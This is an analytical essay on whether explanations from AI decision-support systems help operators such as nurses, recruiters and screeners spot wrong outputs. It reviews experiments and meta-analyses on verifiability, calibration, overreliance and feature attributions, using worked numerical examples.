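Some events are too rare to test at all. A military system that warns of incoming missiles might run for 3,000 days, more than eight years, with no attacks and no false alarms. That would show that it raises false alarms on fewer than one day in 1,000, but not whether it would detect a real attack. The developers could simulate attacks, but the proof would then depend on how closely the simulations matched a real one.

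Monitoring can make up for some of this. A January 2026 opinion piece in Mint argues that regulators should stop asking AI to explain itself and monitor its behaviour instead. A bank doesn't need to know why an automated agent hedged a currency if the bank has set risk limits and a person can step in when the agent crosses one. This works well when the bank can define a violation in advance and detect it quickly. But when hospital software misses a sick patient, the error doesn't cross any limit the software can detect, and the hospital learns of it when the patient gets worse.

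### Which case is the exception

Even if a test measures a system's average reliability perfectly, the operator cannot tell from that average which decisions are wrong. This is Buijsman's main reply to Krishnan. A system may deserve trust in general and still be wrong about a nurse's patient, and seeing why it raised the alert might help her notice the mistake.

Supporters of proven reliability can answer that the nurse needs a calibrated confidence score for each alert rather than a reason. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 70% of the alerts it rates at 70% are correct. On the invented ward, 40 of every 100 alerts are right. Suppose the system rates 40 alerts at 70% and the other 60 at 20%. If the scores are calibrated, 28 of the first group and 12 of the second will be right, which accounts for all 40. Without seeing any reasons, the nurse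 can then call the doctor at once for an alert in the first group and take another set of readings for one in the second.

Such a score is also easier to verify than a tiny error rate. Checking that alerts scored at 70% are right between 65% and 75% of the time takes roughly 320 such alerts, which the ward would produce in about nine months.

Calibration alone isn't enough, though. A system that rated every alert at 40% would be perfectly calibrated, and the nurse would be no better off. A more informative score is still an average over a smaller group, so twelve of the 40 alerts rated at 70% are wrong, and she can't tell which from the score. The score also depends on past cases, so it may be badly off for an unusual patient. Software can flag patients who differ from those in the training data, but Buijsman points out that a model may handle one unusual case sensibly and another absurdly,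 and the flag doesn't distinguish them. He admits that we shouldn't simply assume people would do better if given reasons, since that is partly a question for experiments.

A score also doesn't solve Rudin's problem of adjusting for facts the system doesn't have. If the man has just walked back from the bathroom, the nurse should probably lower a score of 70%, by an amount that depends on how much his raised pulse contributed to it.

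## The case for helping operators check the answer

An operator can sometimes check whether an output is right without knowing how the system produced it. Suppose software on the ward warns the nurse that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and links to the doctor's note recording the reaction. She can read the note in ten seconds and confirm the warning without knowing how the software works. Some researchers think operators most need an easy way to check an output, rather than an account of how it arose.

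### A route through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld set a demanding test for improvement, since the person and the AI together must do better than either would alone.

Their main example is an AI system that reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze herself or trust the system. If the system draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. She only has to check that one route, whereas finding it herself might mean trying every turning.

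A list of feature scores doesn't let the nurse check the answer this way. "Breathing rate 45, pulse 35" may describe exactly what influenced the ward's model, but it can't tell her whether the man will deteriorate. The list will reassure her if the system is wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, and it may lead her to reject a correct alert if the system is right for a bad reason. Sometimes a list exposes a glaring fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld expect this to be rare.

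The same kind of explanation can let an operator check the answer in one task but not in another. If an AI highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a trustworthy biography, that proves where Einstein was born. But when it classifies a film review as positive, highlighting the cheerful phrases proves little, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Even a poor system can help if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a system that identifies images correctly only 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time alone. If she can always tell when the system is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself, so her accuracy is

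0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

They also argue that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. A route drawn through the maze proves that it can be solved, even if the system guessed the answer and drew the route afterwards. They accept that faithful explanations may still help people learn over time what a system can do, and help developers and auditors find its faults.

They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either alone. None of the other 24 showed a clear gain from the explanation. The pattern fits their claim well, but they decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published. The five successes also came from one maze task and four kinds of question answering, which are easier to check than most high-stakes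 work. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance, uses the maze example but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users.

### When people bother to check

Making an answer easy to check helps only if people check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people do so only when the effort seems worthwhile. Dell'Acqua's model is based on the same idea.

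Many explanations may have failed in trials because reading them took as much effort as doing the task. Someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of ingredients if she still has to guess the calories in each one. If so, explanations should reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and people should check more when they are paid more for right answers.

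Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions on 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. Whenever the AI was wrong, its suggested route went through a wall.

| People | What the researchers varied | What they found |
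|---|---|---|
| 340 | Small, medium or large mazes, with or without a drawn route | The route reduced overreliance in large mazes only |
| 340, half of them from the first experiment | A drawn route, or written directions ("left, up, right") | Overreliance was lower with the drawn route; written directions were no better than none |
| 286, all but 31 from the first two | Drawings that stopped, or turned blue, where the route crossed a wall | Overreliance fell to 0% with the blue line |
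| 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | Overreliance was lower with higher pay, and lower with a drawn route |
| 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for drawings than for directions |

Most of this supports the account, but the results for the medium mazes do not. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that a drawn route would reduce overreliance there too, and they suggest that the mazes were not hard enough. They may be right, but their account sets no difficulty threshold in advance, so they could excuse almost any failed prediction this way.

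The 0% figure is also uncertain because only 15 people saw the blue line, and each saw about three wrong suggestions. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of testing, the true rate could be nearly 7% even with no mistakes in 45 cases, and possibly higher because the cases weren't fully independent.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers made every mistake visible. If the ward's system is wrong about the man, the screen will show nothing as obvious as a line passing through a maze wall. The experiment on pay may carry over better, since a hospital can influence whether nurses check alerts by changing their workload as well as the display. But earning 50 cents for a maze is very different from being responsible for a patient, and Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test high-stakes work.

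### Making people decide first

Designers can also encourage people to think by delaying the AI's answer. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs, which they called cognitive forcing, on people making choices about nutrition. One design made people wait before they saw the AI's answer, and another made them decide for themselves first. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, these designs reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers but also on its right ones.

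Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that the 2021 results combined several designs, which makes it hard to tell what effect each had. In their three experiments on the timing of advice, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, as a border officer might, with help from a system that was right 92.5% of the time.

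In the first experiment, 80 people sometimes saw the system's verdict alongside the photographs and sometimes had to ask for it. They asked in about 27% of cases, apparently when they were unsure, and then tended to follow it. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but sometimes had to ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They seem to have asked when they doubted the verdict, and they were then less likely to follow it, even when it was right. Neither arrangement measurably changed overall accuracy.

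In the third experiment, 86 people sometimes made their own decision first and saw the system's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their decision. The table shows how often their final answers were wrong.

| Wrong answers, as a share of all decisions | Verdict shown with the photographs | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
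| Followed an incorrect verdict | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the system, so saw no verdict | – | 1.92% |
| **Total** | **7.70%** | **6.83%** |

The difference between the totals could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance, but in this experiment both fell. People did worse overall on the cases the system got wrong, because nothing prompted them to look again when they and the system made the same mistake. The ward has the same weakness, because a nurse who thinks a patient is fine gets no warning if the system also rates the patient as fine.

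The participants were members of the public, and the system made few mistakes for them to catch. Border officers might respond differently to advice they see all day.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI system judge each case separately, instead of the AI advising people. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie.

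The method can be better than any of its members. Suppose each person is right with probability h, the system is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the system are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

If people are right 80% of the time (h = 0.8) and the system is right 85% of the time (a = 0.85), the method is right about 91% of the time (0.68 + 0.096 + 0.136). The second person would have to judge the 29% of cases where the first person and the system disagree. But if people are only guessing (h = 0.5) and the system is right 87% of the time (a = 0.87), the method is right about 69% of the time, much less often than the system alone.

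Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 decisions about matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether defendants would be arrested again. They combined the answers people gave without AI advice in every possible pair and compared the results with the decisions of people who received advice. Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. They also did better than advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all involving hotel reviews, which people judged little better than chance.

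Most of the gain came from people's reluctance to change their minds. The next table shows what happened when the first person and the system disagreed.

| | Person given advice | Separate second person |
|---|---|---|
| System was right: sided with it | 34% | 71% |
| System was wrong: sided against it | 80% | 47% |

Separate judgments were therefore worse at catching the system's mistakes. They were still more accurate on average because the system was right 77% of the time, and its correct answers helped more people than its mistakes harmed. A hospital that wanted the highest average accuracy might accept this tradeoff, but a regulator who wanted human oversight to stop rare but disastrous errors would have reason to hesitate.

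The method also had the help of a second person, who decided the ties that arose in 22% to 49% of cases, while the people who received advice had no colleague to help them. Some of the improvement may come from that second opinion. And because the researchers combined old answers, these data don't show how doctors would behave if they knew they had a machine and a colleague as backup.

### Evidence without a recommendation

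In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. On the ward, such a system might list infection, pain and blood loss as possible causes of the man's fast pulse. It could note that his breathing had quickened since noon, which supports infection, and that his temperature was only 37.9°C, which counts against it. The nurse would then decide what to do.

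Fok and Weld suggest that this could keep people involved and stop them from fixing on the first answer they see. A variation on their maze shows why the evidence should cover every option. Suppose a person has to decide which of three exits is closest. A route to one exit shows that she can reach it, but she would still have to search for the other two. If she had the shortest routes to all three, she could see at a glance which exit is closest. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing all three routes would improve people's decisions and that showing only one would not.

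Even when a system only lists evidence, it still selects which causes to include and which facts to put beside them, so a nurse could rely too much on a list that omitted the right cause. Comparing several possible causes would also take her longer than reading one recommendation.

### Decisions a person can explain without the AI

Buijsman's proposal combines several of these ideas. He would allow an opaque system to support a high-stakes decision if the person responsible can fully explain the final decision without referring to the system. He would avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, because they leave a person little to do except agree or object.

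He gives three examples:

- A system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best tell them apart. Doctors explain their diagnosis by the test results.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either saw a possible cancer, the woman went for further tests. The arrangement saved work and found more cancers.
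- A health insurer's system approves straightforward claims automatically. An employee examines all the others without AI help, and can give reasons for any refusal.

On the ward, this would mean replacing the "high risk" mark with a suggestion, such as a blood test for infection. If the result was bad, the nurse could phone the doctor and cite it, without having to defend the software's risk rating.

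This arrangement is attractive because it gives the operator something to check and leaves her with reasons of her own. The sepsis example shows this best. The screening example fits less well, since some women go for further tests only because the AI flagged them. Buijsman admits that sending them for tests is itself a high-stakes decision, but replies that their final diagnosis doesn't depend on the system.

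The proposal also leaves it hard to notice what the system fails to suggest. Suppose the sepsis system suggested fewer tests for patients from one ethnic group. Doctors could explain every diagnosis they made from the results they had, but their explanations wouldn't mention the tests that nobody ordered. The problem is milder for the insurer, because an employee who receives a claim knows that the system did not approve it. To find discrimination, someone would still have to compare the system's suggestions across groups, as Krishnan recommends.

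### The limits of checking

Checking takes effort, and people may resent it. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A supplier who asked nurses which screen they preferred might therefore choose the one that led to worse decisions. Operators also have more time in some settings than in others, so a check that suits an office may be useless in a cockpit.

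An operator must also know enough to recognise a right answer. Anyone can see a line cross a wall, but only someone who can read a heart trace can check an answer against a marked section of it. Fok and Weld draw here on research into group problem-solving, where a member with the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognise it and she has the time and motivation to demonstrate it.

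Many outputs cannot be checked before somebody has to act. The ward's alert is a forecast for the next eight hours. The nurse can retake the man's pulse to check the system's reading, but she can't look up whether he will deteriorate. The same is true of predictions that a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default. Fok and Weld concede that most of the tasks researchers study are like this, and that no explanation can remove the uncertainty.

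For such cases they suggest relying on whichever is more likely to be right, the person or the system. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and she hasn't made a poor choice if it happens to fail that day. This is sensible, but the operator is then back to depending on somebody else's tests, as London and other defenders of proven reliability recommend.

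Feedback might teach operators more than any display. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The reanalysis compared how well the person and the AI performed together against whichever performed better alone. Joint performance was 0.30 standard deviations better when people had both explanations and feedback, but 0.31 worse when they had explanations without feedback.

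The positive figure comes from only 24 of 370 results, and the true value could be zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided feedback may also have differed in other ways. Feedback also made no clear difference when people had no explanations. These results give little support to replacing explanations with feedback, but they suggest that people may need to see how past cases turned out before an explanation can help them.

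On the ward, good feedback would be hard to get. If the nurse calls the doctor and antibiotics stop an infection early, the man will not deteriorate, and the correct alert will look like a false alarm. Treatment masked the danger of asthma in the pneumonia data in the same way. Nurses would learn more from alerts they dismissed, because those patients went without the extra care, and from cases where a patient deteriorated without an alert. The hospital would have to collect those cases and show them to the nurses, who have often gone home by the time the outcome is known.

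## Whether explanations help operators spot wrong answers

An explanation improves trust calibration if it makes an operator better at telling an AI system's right outputs from its wrong ones. Researchers usually test this by giving some people the AI's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. They have now run enough of these trials to average the results.

### What the pooled trials show

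The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) statistically averages the results of 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). In every study, people chose between fixed options, and Haag measured how often they chose correctly.

One of two comparisons involved 4,589 participants, who had either AI advice with an explanation or no help at all. Those with explained advice scored 0.52 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). This shows that explained AI advice helps, but not what the explanation itself contributed, because the other group had no advice at all.

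In the other comparison, all 7,706 participants had AI advice, but only some also had an explanation. The explanation added just 0.09 standard deviations. If the standard deviation in some experiment were 10 percentage points (an invented figure), people given advice with an explanation would get about five more answers right in every 100 than they would alone, but less than one more than they would with advice only.

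Two earlier meta-analyses found similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles, and *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) covered 14. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the true average could plausibly be from the estimate.

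| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explained advice compared with no AI | Explained advice compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The estimate barely moved as articles were added, so the last column shouldn't be read as progress. The newest range is the only one that excludes zero, because more data made it narrower. The three results draw on some of the same experiments, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

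Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or researchers dropping participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its range again includes zero. Haag found no such pattern when he compared explained advice with no AI, so the evidence that the advice itself helps looks stronger.

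The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. That is plausible, but he can't test it with his data because few studies measured the fit.

An average near zero could hide settings where explanations help a lot and others where they do harm. Schemmer and colleagues, with only 999 observations for this comparison, calculated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. With more data, Haag found that five unusual results accounted for most of the disagreement between studies. Without them, the average was 0.10 and the remaining studies largely agreed. So a small effect is probably typical, and large effects in either direction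 are exceptions.

Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, while Haag's counted advice with a confidence score as advice alone. Haag's figure is therefore more relevant to a hospital that already shows nurses a confidence score, although many people in his comparison group saw no score.

### How accuracy can hide more followed mistakes

Both researchers' averages concern accuracy, and accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. A short calculation shows how. Suppose that

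- a is the share of the AI's outputs that are right
- r is the share of right outputs that the operator follows
- w is the share of wrong outputs that she follows
- h is how often she is right when she sets the output aside and decides for herself.

If the output is right, she is right when she follows it, and also when she sets it aside but reaches the right answer anyway. If the output is wrong, she is right only when she sets it aside and then decides correctly. Her accuracy is therefore

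a[r + (1 − r)h] + (1 − a)(1 − w)h

In an invented example, the AI is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and the operator is right 70% of the time when deciding alone (h = 0.7). Without an explanation, she follows 95% of right outputs and 80% of wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises these shares to 99% and 92%. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| What happens | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
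|---|---|---|
| AI right, operator follows it | 855 | 891 |
| AI right, operator sets it aside and is right anyway | 31.5 | 6.3 |
| AI right, operator sets it aside and is wrong | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| AI wrong, operator follows it | 80 | 92 |
| AI wrong, operator sets it aside and is right | 14 | 5.6 |
| AI wrong, operator sets it aside and is also wrong | 6 | 2.4 |
| **Right decisions** | **900.5** | **902.9** |

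Accuracy rises from 90.05% to 90.29%, so the explanation would look slightly helpful in a trial that measured only accuracy. But the number of AI mistakes the operator leaves uncorrected also rises, from 86 (80 + 6) to 94.4 (92 + 2.4). She has also become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. She was 15 percentage points more likely to follow a right output than a wrong one, and now she is only seven points more likely.

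With the explanation, operators wrongly reject 10.8 fewer right answers but leave 8.4 more AI errors uncorrected. The explanation therefore increases total harm if an uncorrected AI error does more than about 1.3 times (10.8 ÷ 8.4) as much harm as a wrongly rejected right answer.

The explanation might well be worth having for the ward's alerts, because missing a patient is far worse than raising a false alarm. But suppose the hospital used another system to decide which patients could safely go home. Staff would send a sick patient home if they followed a wrong output, and keep a healthy patient in bed for another night if they rejected a right one. Sending a sick patient home is surely more than 1.3 times as bad, so the same explanation would do harm.

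The result also depends on the operator's skill. With the same changes in r and w, accuracy rises only if she is right less than 75% of the time when she decides for herself. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall from 91.35% to 90.63%, because the explanation would lead her to abandon correct decisions. An explanation that helps beginners a little could therefore harm experts, even if it persuaded both equally.

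### Trials with feature attributions and other explanations

Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants worked on book reviews, beer reviews or questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's confidence in its answer, while others saw explanations of its top answer or its top two, some of them written by human experts. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

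The expert-written explanations rule out the possibility that the result was poor because a machine had explained its answer badly, and a skilled writer can also make a good case for a wrong answer.

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on hiring with 1,403 participants. Each participant acted as a recruiter for a car company and judged whether 16 applicants, half of whom were suitable, were suited to be its head of quality management. Everyone except a control group received advice, 75% of which was right. Cecil and colleagues assigned the wrong advice to applicants at random, so it did not fall mainly on the hardest cases.

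Three of the experiments tested explanations, all on students. Two used heat maps to colour the words in a CV that had supposedly influenced the system's verdict. The third used bar charts to show how well the applicant met each requirement. The researchers hoped the charts would expose mistakes, since a row of full green bars beside the verdict "unsuitable" should look odd.

| Share of decisions that were right | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
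|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Heat maps, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bar charts | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

The groups given explained advice did slightly better each time, but the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. In the first experiment, only the group with explanations did significantly better than the group without advice, but a direct comparison of the two groups with advice doesn't show that the explanations made the difference.

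In Cecil and colleagues' first heat map experiment, people given wrong advice answered correctly 61.1% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people given no advice. Explanations did not reliably reduce this harm. They raised the odds of a correct answer despite wrong advice by 26% in that experiment, lowered them by 25% when there was no time limit, and raised them by 7% with bar charts. All three results could be due to chance. They come from only 517 people, because the other participants received no advice or took part in experiments without explanations, so a modest benefit is still possible.

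When the advice was wrong, people who saw the bar charts were more confident in their decisions than those who saw only the advice, but no more accurate. This is worrying because a recruiter who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients from case descriptions. Some of the clinicians had advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and explanations did not reliably offset the loss. This result should trouble supporters of an explanation requirement more than the hiring experiments do, because the participants had medical training and a consistent bias is the sort of fault an explanation ought to reveal.

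Spatola's 2024 experiments are more encouraging. People solved reasoning problems with help from a chatbot that either gave them answers or explained how to find them. When the chatbot later got worse, the performance of people who had received explanations fell less than that of people used to plain answers. However, the explanations taught people how to do the task, not why the chatbot had given a particular answer. They may have helped by keeping people in practice, which a list of feature scores would not do.

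### Written reasons from language models

Language models can attach a fluent paragraph of reasons to any recommendation. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such paragraphs in a real competition, the 2024 health challenge run by MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds projects with a social purpose. The researchers recruited 72 people connected with the programme, whom they counted as experts, and 156 community volunteers to screen 48 of the entries for the next round.

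Screeners worked without AI help, with a pass or fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with both a recommendation and a written rationale. The rationales did not describe how GPT-4 had reached its recommendations. Lane and colleagues wanted to know how people would respond to persuasive but possibly unfounded reasons.

When judging subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference for objective criteria, which they could check against the application. Experts and volunteers responded in much the same way. This fits Fok and Weld's view that people need something they can check, since the rationale had the most influence where screeners had little to check it against.

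Screeners who clicked around more when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds were also more likely to overrule it, especially if the AI gave a rationale. Careful reading may have led them to spot mistakes, but they may equally have doubted the recommendation from the start and looked for reasons to reject it.

Following the AI more often did not lead to better decisions. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions by the 228 screeners. It reports that both groups with AI help made better decisions than people working without it, but that adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with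 rationales did not.

The versions differ on whether recommendations with rationales are better than no AI. In all of them, though, adding a rationale to the recommendation did not help, and this is the comparison that matters for an explanation requirement. According to Wright, an independent panel of experts provided the standard for a good decision. Screeners with rationales were especially likely to follow the AI when it wrongly recommended rejecting an entry that the panel would have kept. "Wrongly" here means only that the panel disagreed with the AI, because the panel's view is also a judgement and nobody yet knows which projects will succeed.

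Chen, Li and colleagues (*AI Knows Best?*, 2025) ran a smaller experiment that recorded each kind of mistake. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone judged 20 examples in each of five conditions, including no AI, GPT-4's verdict alone, and its verdict with written reasoning. GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time.

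| | Tutors | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Right decisions** | | |
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Verdict alone | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Verdict with reasoning | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| **Wrong decisions where the AI was wrong** | | |
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict alone | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict with reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| **Seconds per example** | | |
| Verdict alone | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Verdict with reasoning | 10.3 | 11.9 |

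Chen and colleagues found that written reasoning made people follow more of the AI's wrong verdicts and reject fewer of its right ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not change significantly. The reasoning also took much longer to read. Highlighting the important words instead did not increase overreliance or improve accuracy, and it took just as long. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

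The AI's mistakes fell on examples that people also found hard. Tutors working without AI help were right about 70% of the time overall, but only about 48% of the time on the examples that the AI got wrong. On these figures, between two thirds and four fifths of what looks like overreliance in such cases may be mistakes that people would have made anyway.

This also affects the earlier calculation, which assumed that the operator is equally accurate in all cases. If, like the tutors, she is instead right 48% of the time when the AI is wrong and 75% of the time when it is right, then with the explanation she would accept 5.8 more AI errors per 1,000 cases but wrongly reject nine fewer right answers. Total harm would rise only if an uncorrected AI error did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected right answer. Persuasive explanations do less damage where the operator would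 have missed the AI's mistakes anyway, though she is then a weak safeguard with or without them.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich and colleagues found that adding a language model's rationales to its predictions did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy. People did rely on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The accuracy result matches that of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. These experiments used different tasks and participants, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing, but none of them tested a nurse or a controller on a live system.

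Written explanations can still help people understand an AI system. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier project, XAIStories, that used a language model to turn feature attributions into short stories. About nine in ten general users found the stories more convincing than the attributions alone. People who read the stories also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, but they agreed with its decisions no more or less than before. Buijsman argues that current explanations fail because people don't come to understand the system, yet in this project better understanding didn't change overall agreement. Readers may have agreed with different decisions, however, and agreement alone can't show whether they caught more mistakes.

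### Explanations that make people resist

Explanations may sometimes reduce reliance. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues argue in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (2022) that people who can see how an algorithm works may overrule it more. One reason they give is that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex processes. A manager who can read the algorithm's rules may think she has found a flaw when she has misunderstood the rules. Sara Brown, who summarised the research for MIT's business school, advises business leaders to expect this second-guessing.

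Researchers have found that people may accept advice from an opaque algorithm more readily if respected colleagues helped to develop and test it. For example, a nurse might trust a hospital algorithm's alerts because an experienced colleague had tried them for a month. That could be a good reason to trust them if the colleague had kept count of how often they were right.

Operators' resistance to AI outputs is useful only if they mainly resist the wrong ones. In their review, Raees and Papangelis also looked at whether explanations and other measures improved reliance, and counted seven experiments with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. A supplier who adds an explanation without testing it therefore can't know whether it will improve reliance or make it worse.

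### What volunteers can show about trained operators

Most of this evidence comes from people who don't do the job. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI system. A volunteer who spends 20 minutes judging reviews has little to lose by being wrong and little knowledge to test an explanation against. An experienced nurse might notice at once that a list of factors makes no medical sense. On the invented ward, a nurse with six patients would also see about 90 alerts in 150 night shifts, and could learn which explanations tend to accompany false alarms.

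Operators may also be worse at catching mistakes in real work than in experiments. Volunteers know they are being tested, and the AI in these experiments is often wrong in a fifth or a quarter of cases, which keeps them alert. A radiologist whose system makes one mistake in 200 scans has much less reason to read each explanation, particularly at the end of a long shift.

The few experiments with trained people give little reason to expect much better results from them. Cecil and colleagues tested 242 human resources workers but gave them no explanations. The workers were right 71.4% of the time with right advice and 55.9% with wrong advice, almost the same as students. Half of them worked in recruitment, but they averaged only three years' experience. Chen and colleagues' tutors followed fewer wrong verdicts than members of the public did, but showing them reasoning still raised the share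 they followed from 66% to 75%. The tutors also rejected more right verdicts, so they were less accurate overall. Their average age was 22, and more experienced teachers might do better.

It is fair to conclude that adding an explanation does not reliably help people catch wrong answers, and that professional training alone doesn't seem to change this. Some explanations might still help trained operators who have used a system for months, but hardly anybody has tested that.

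A hospital could test it on its own ward, provided it counted the right thing. The number of cases needed in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference by the usual 5% standard, is roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. Take the invented explanation that raised accuracy from 90.05% to 90.29%. To detect that change, the hospital would need about 240,000 cases in each group. To detect that operators were following 92% of wrong outputs instead of 80%, it would need only about 127 wrong outputs in each group. With a system that is wrong one time in ten, that means some 1,270 cases, and more if many of them come from the same few operators. A supplier who reports only that accuracy did not fall has therefore shown very little, while one who counts the wrong outputs that operators followed could find the problem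 in a trial of ordinary size.

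## Whether explanations show what the system did and why it failed

An explanation that doesn't help a nurse make a decision might still help someone repair the system later, but only if it is faithful. Suppose the system in the invented ward misses patients because it relies on how many notes the nurses write, but its explanations list the pulse readings as the cause. The hospital might replace its pulse monitors, and the system would still miss patients. Without an explanation, the engineers would at least know they had to keep looking for the cause.

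### What a correct score can hide

Many feature attributions use a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players. For the ward's alert, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the rise in the patient's risk.

A hypothetical model uses two warning signs, low blood pressure and high blood lactate. Lactate often rises when the body's tissues are short of oxygen.

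| Signs present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| High lactate only | 30% |
| Low blood pressure only | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

A patient with both signs has a risk 50 points higher than a patient with neither. Shapley's rule divides those 50 points between the signs by adding them one at a time, in both orders, and averaging what each sign contributes.

| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
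|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Blood pressure first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| **Average** | **30** | **20** |

The nurse's screen would therefore show "lactate 30, blood pressure 20". These scores are correct by the rule's own definition. But high lactate alone adds only 20 points and low blood pressure alone adds only 10. The other 20 points arise only when the two signs occur together:

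60 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 20

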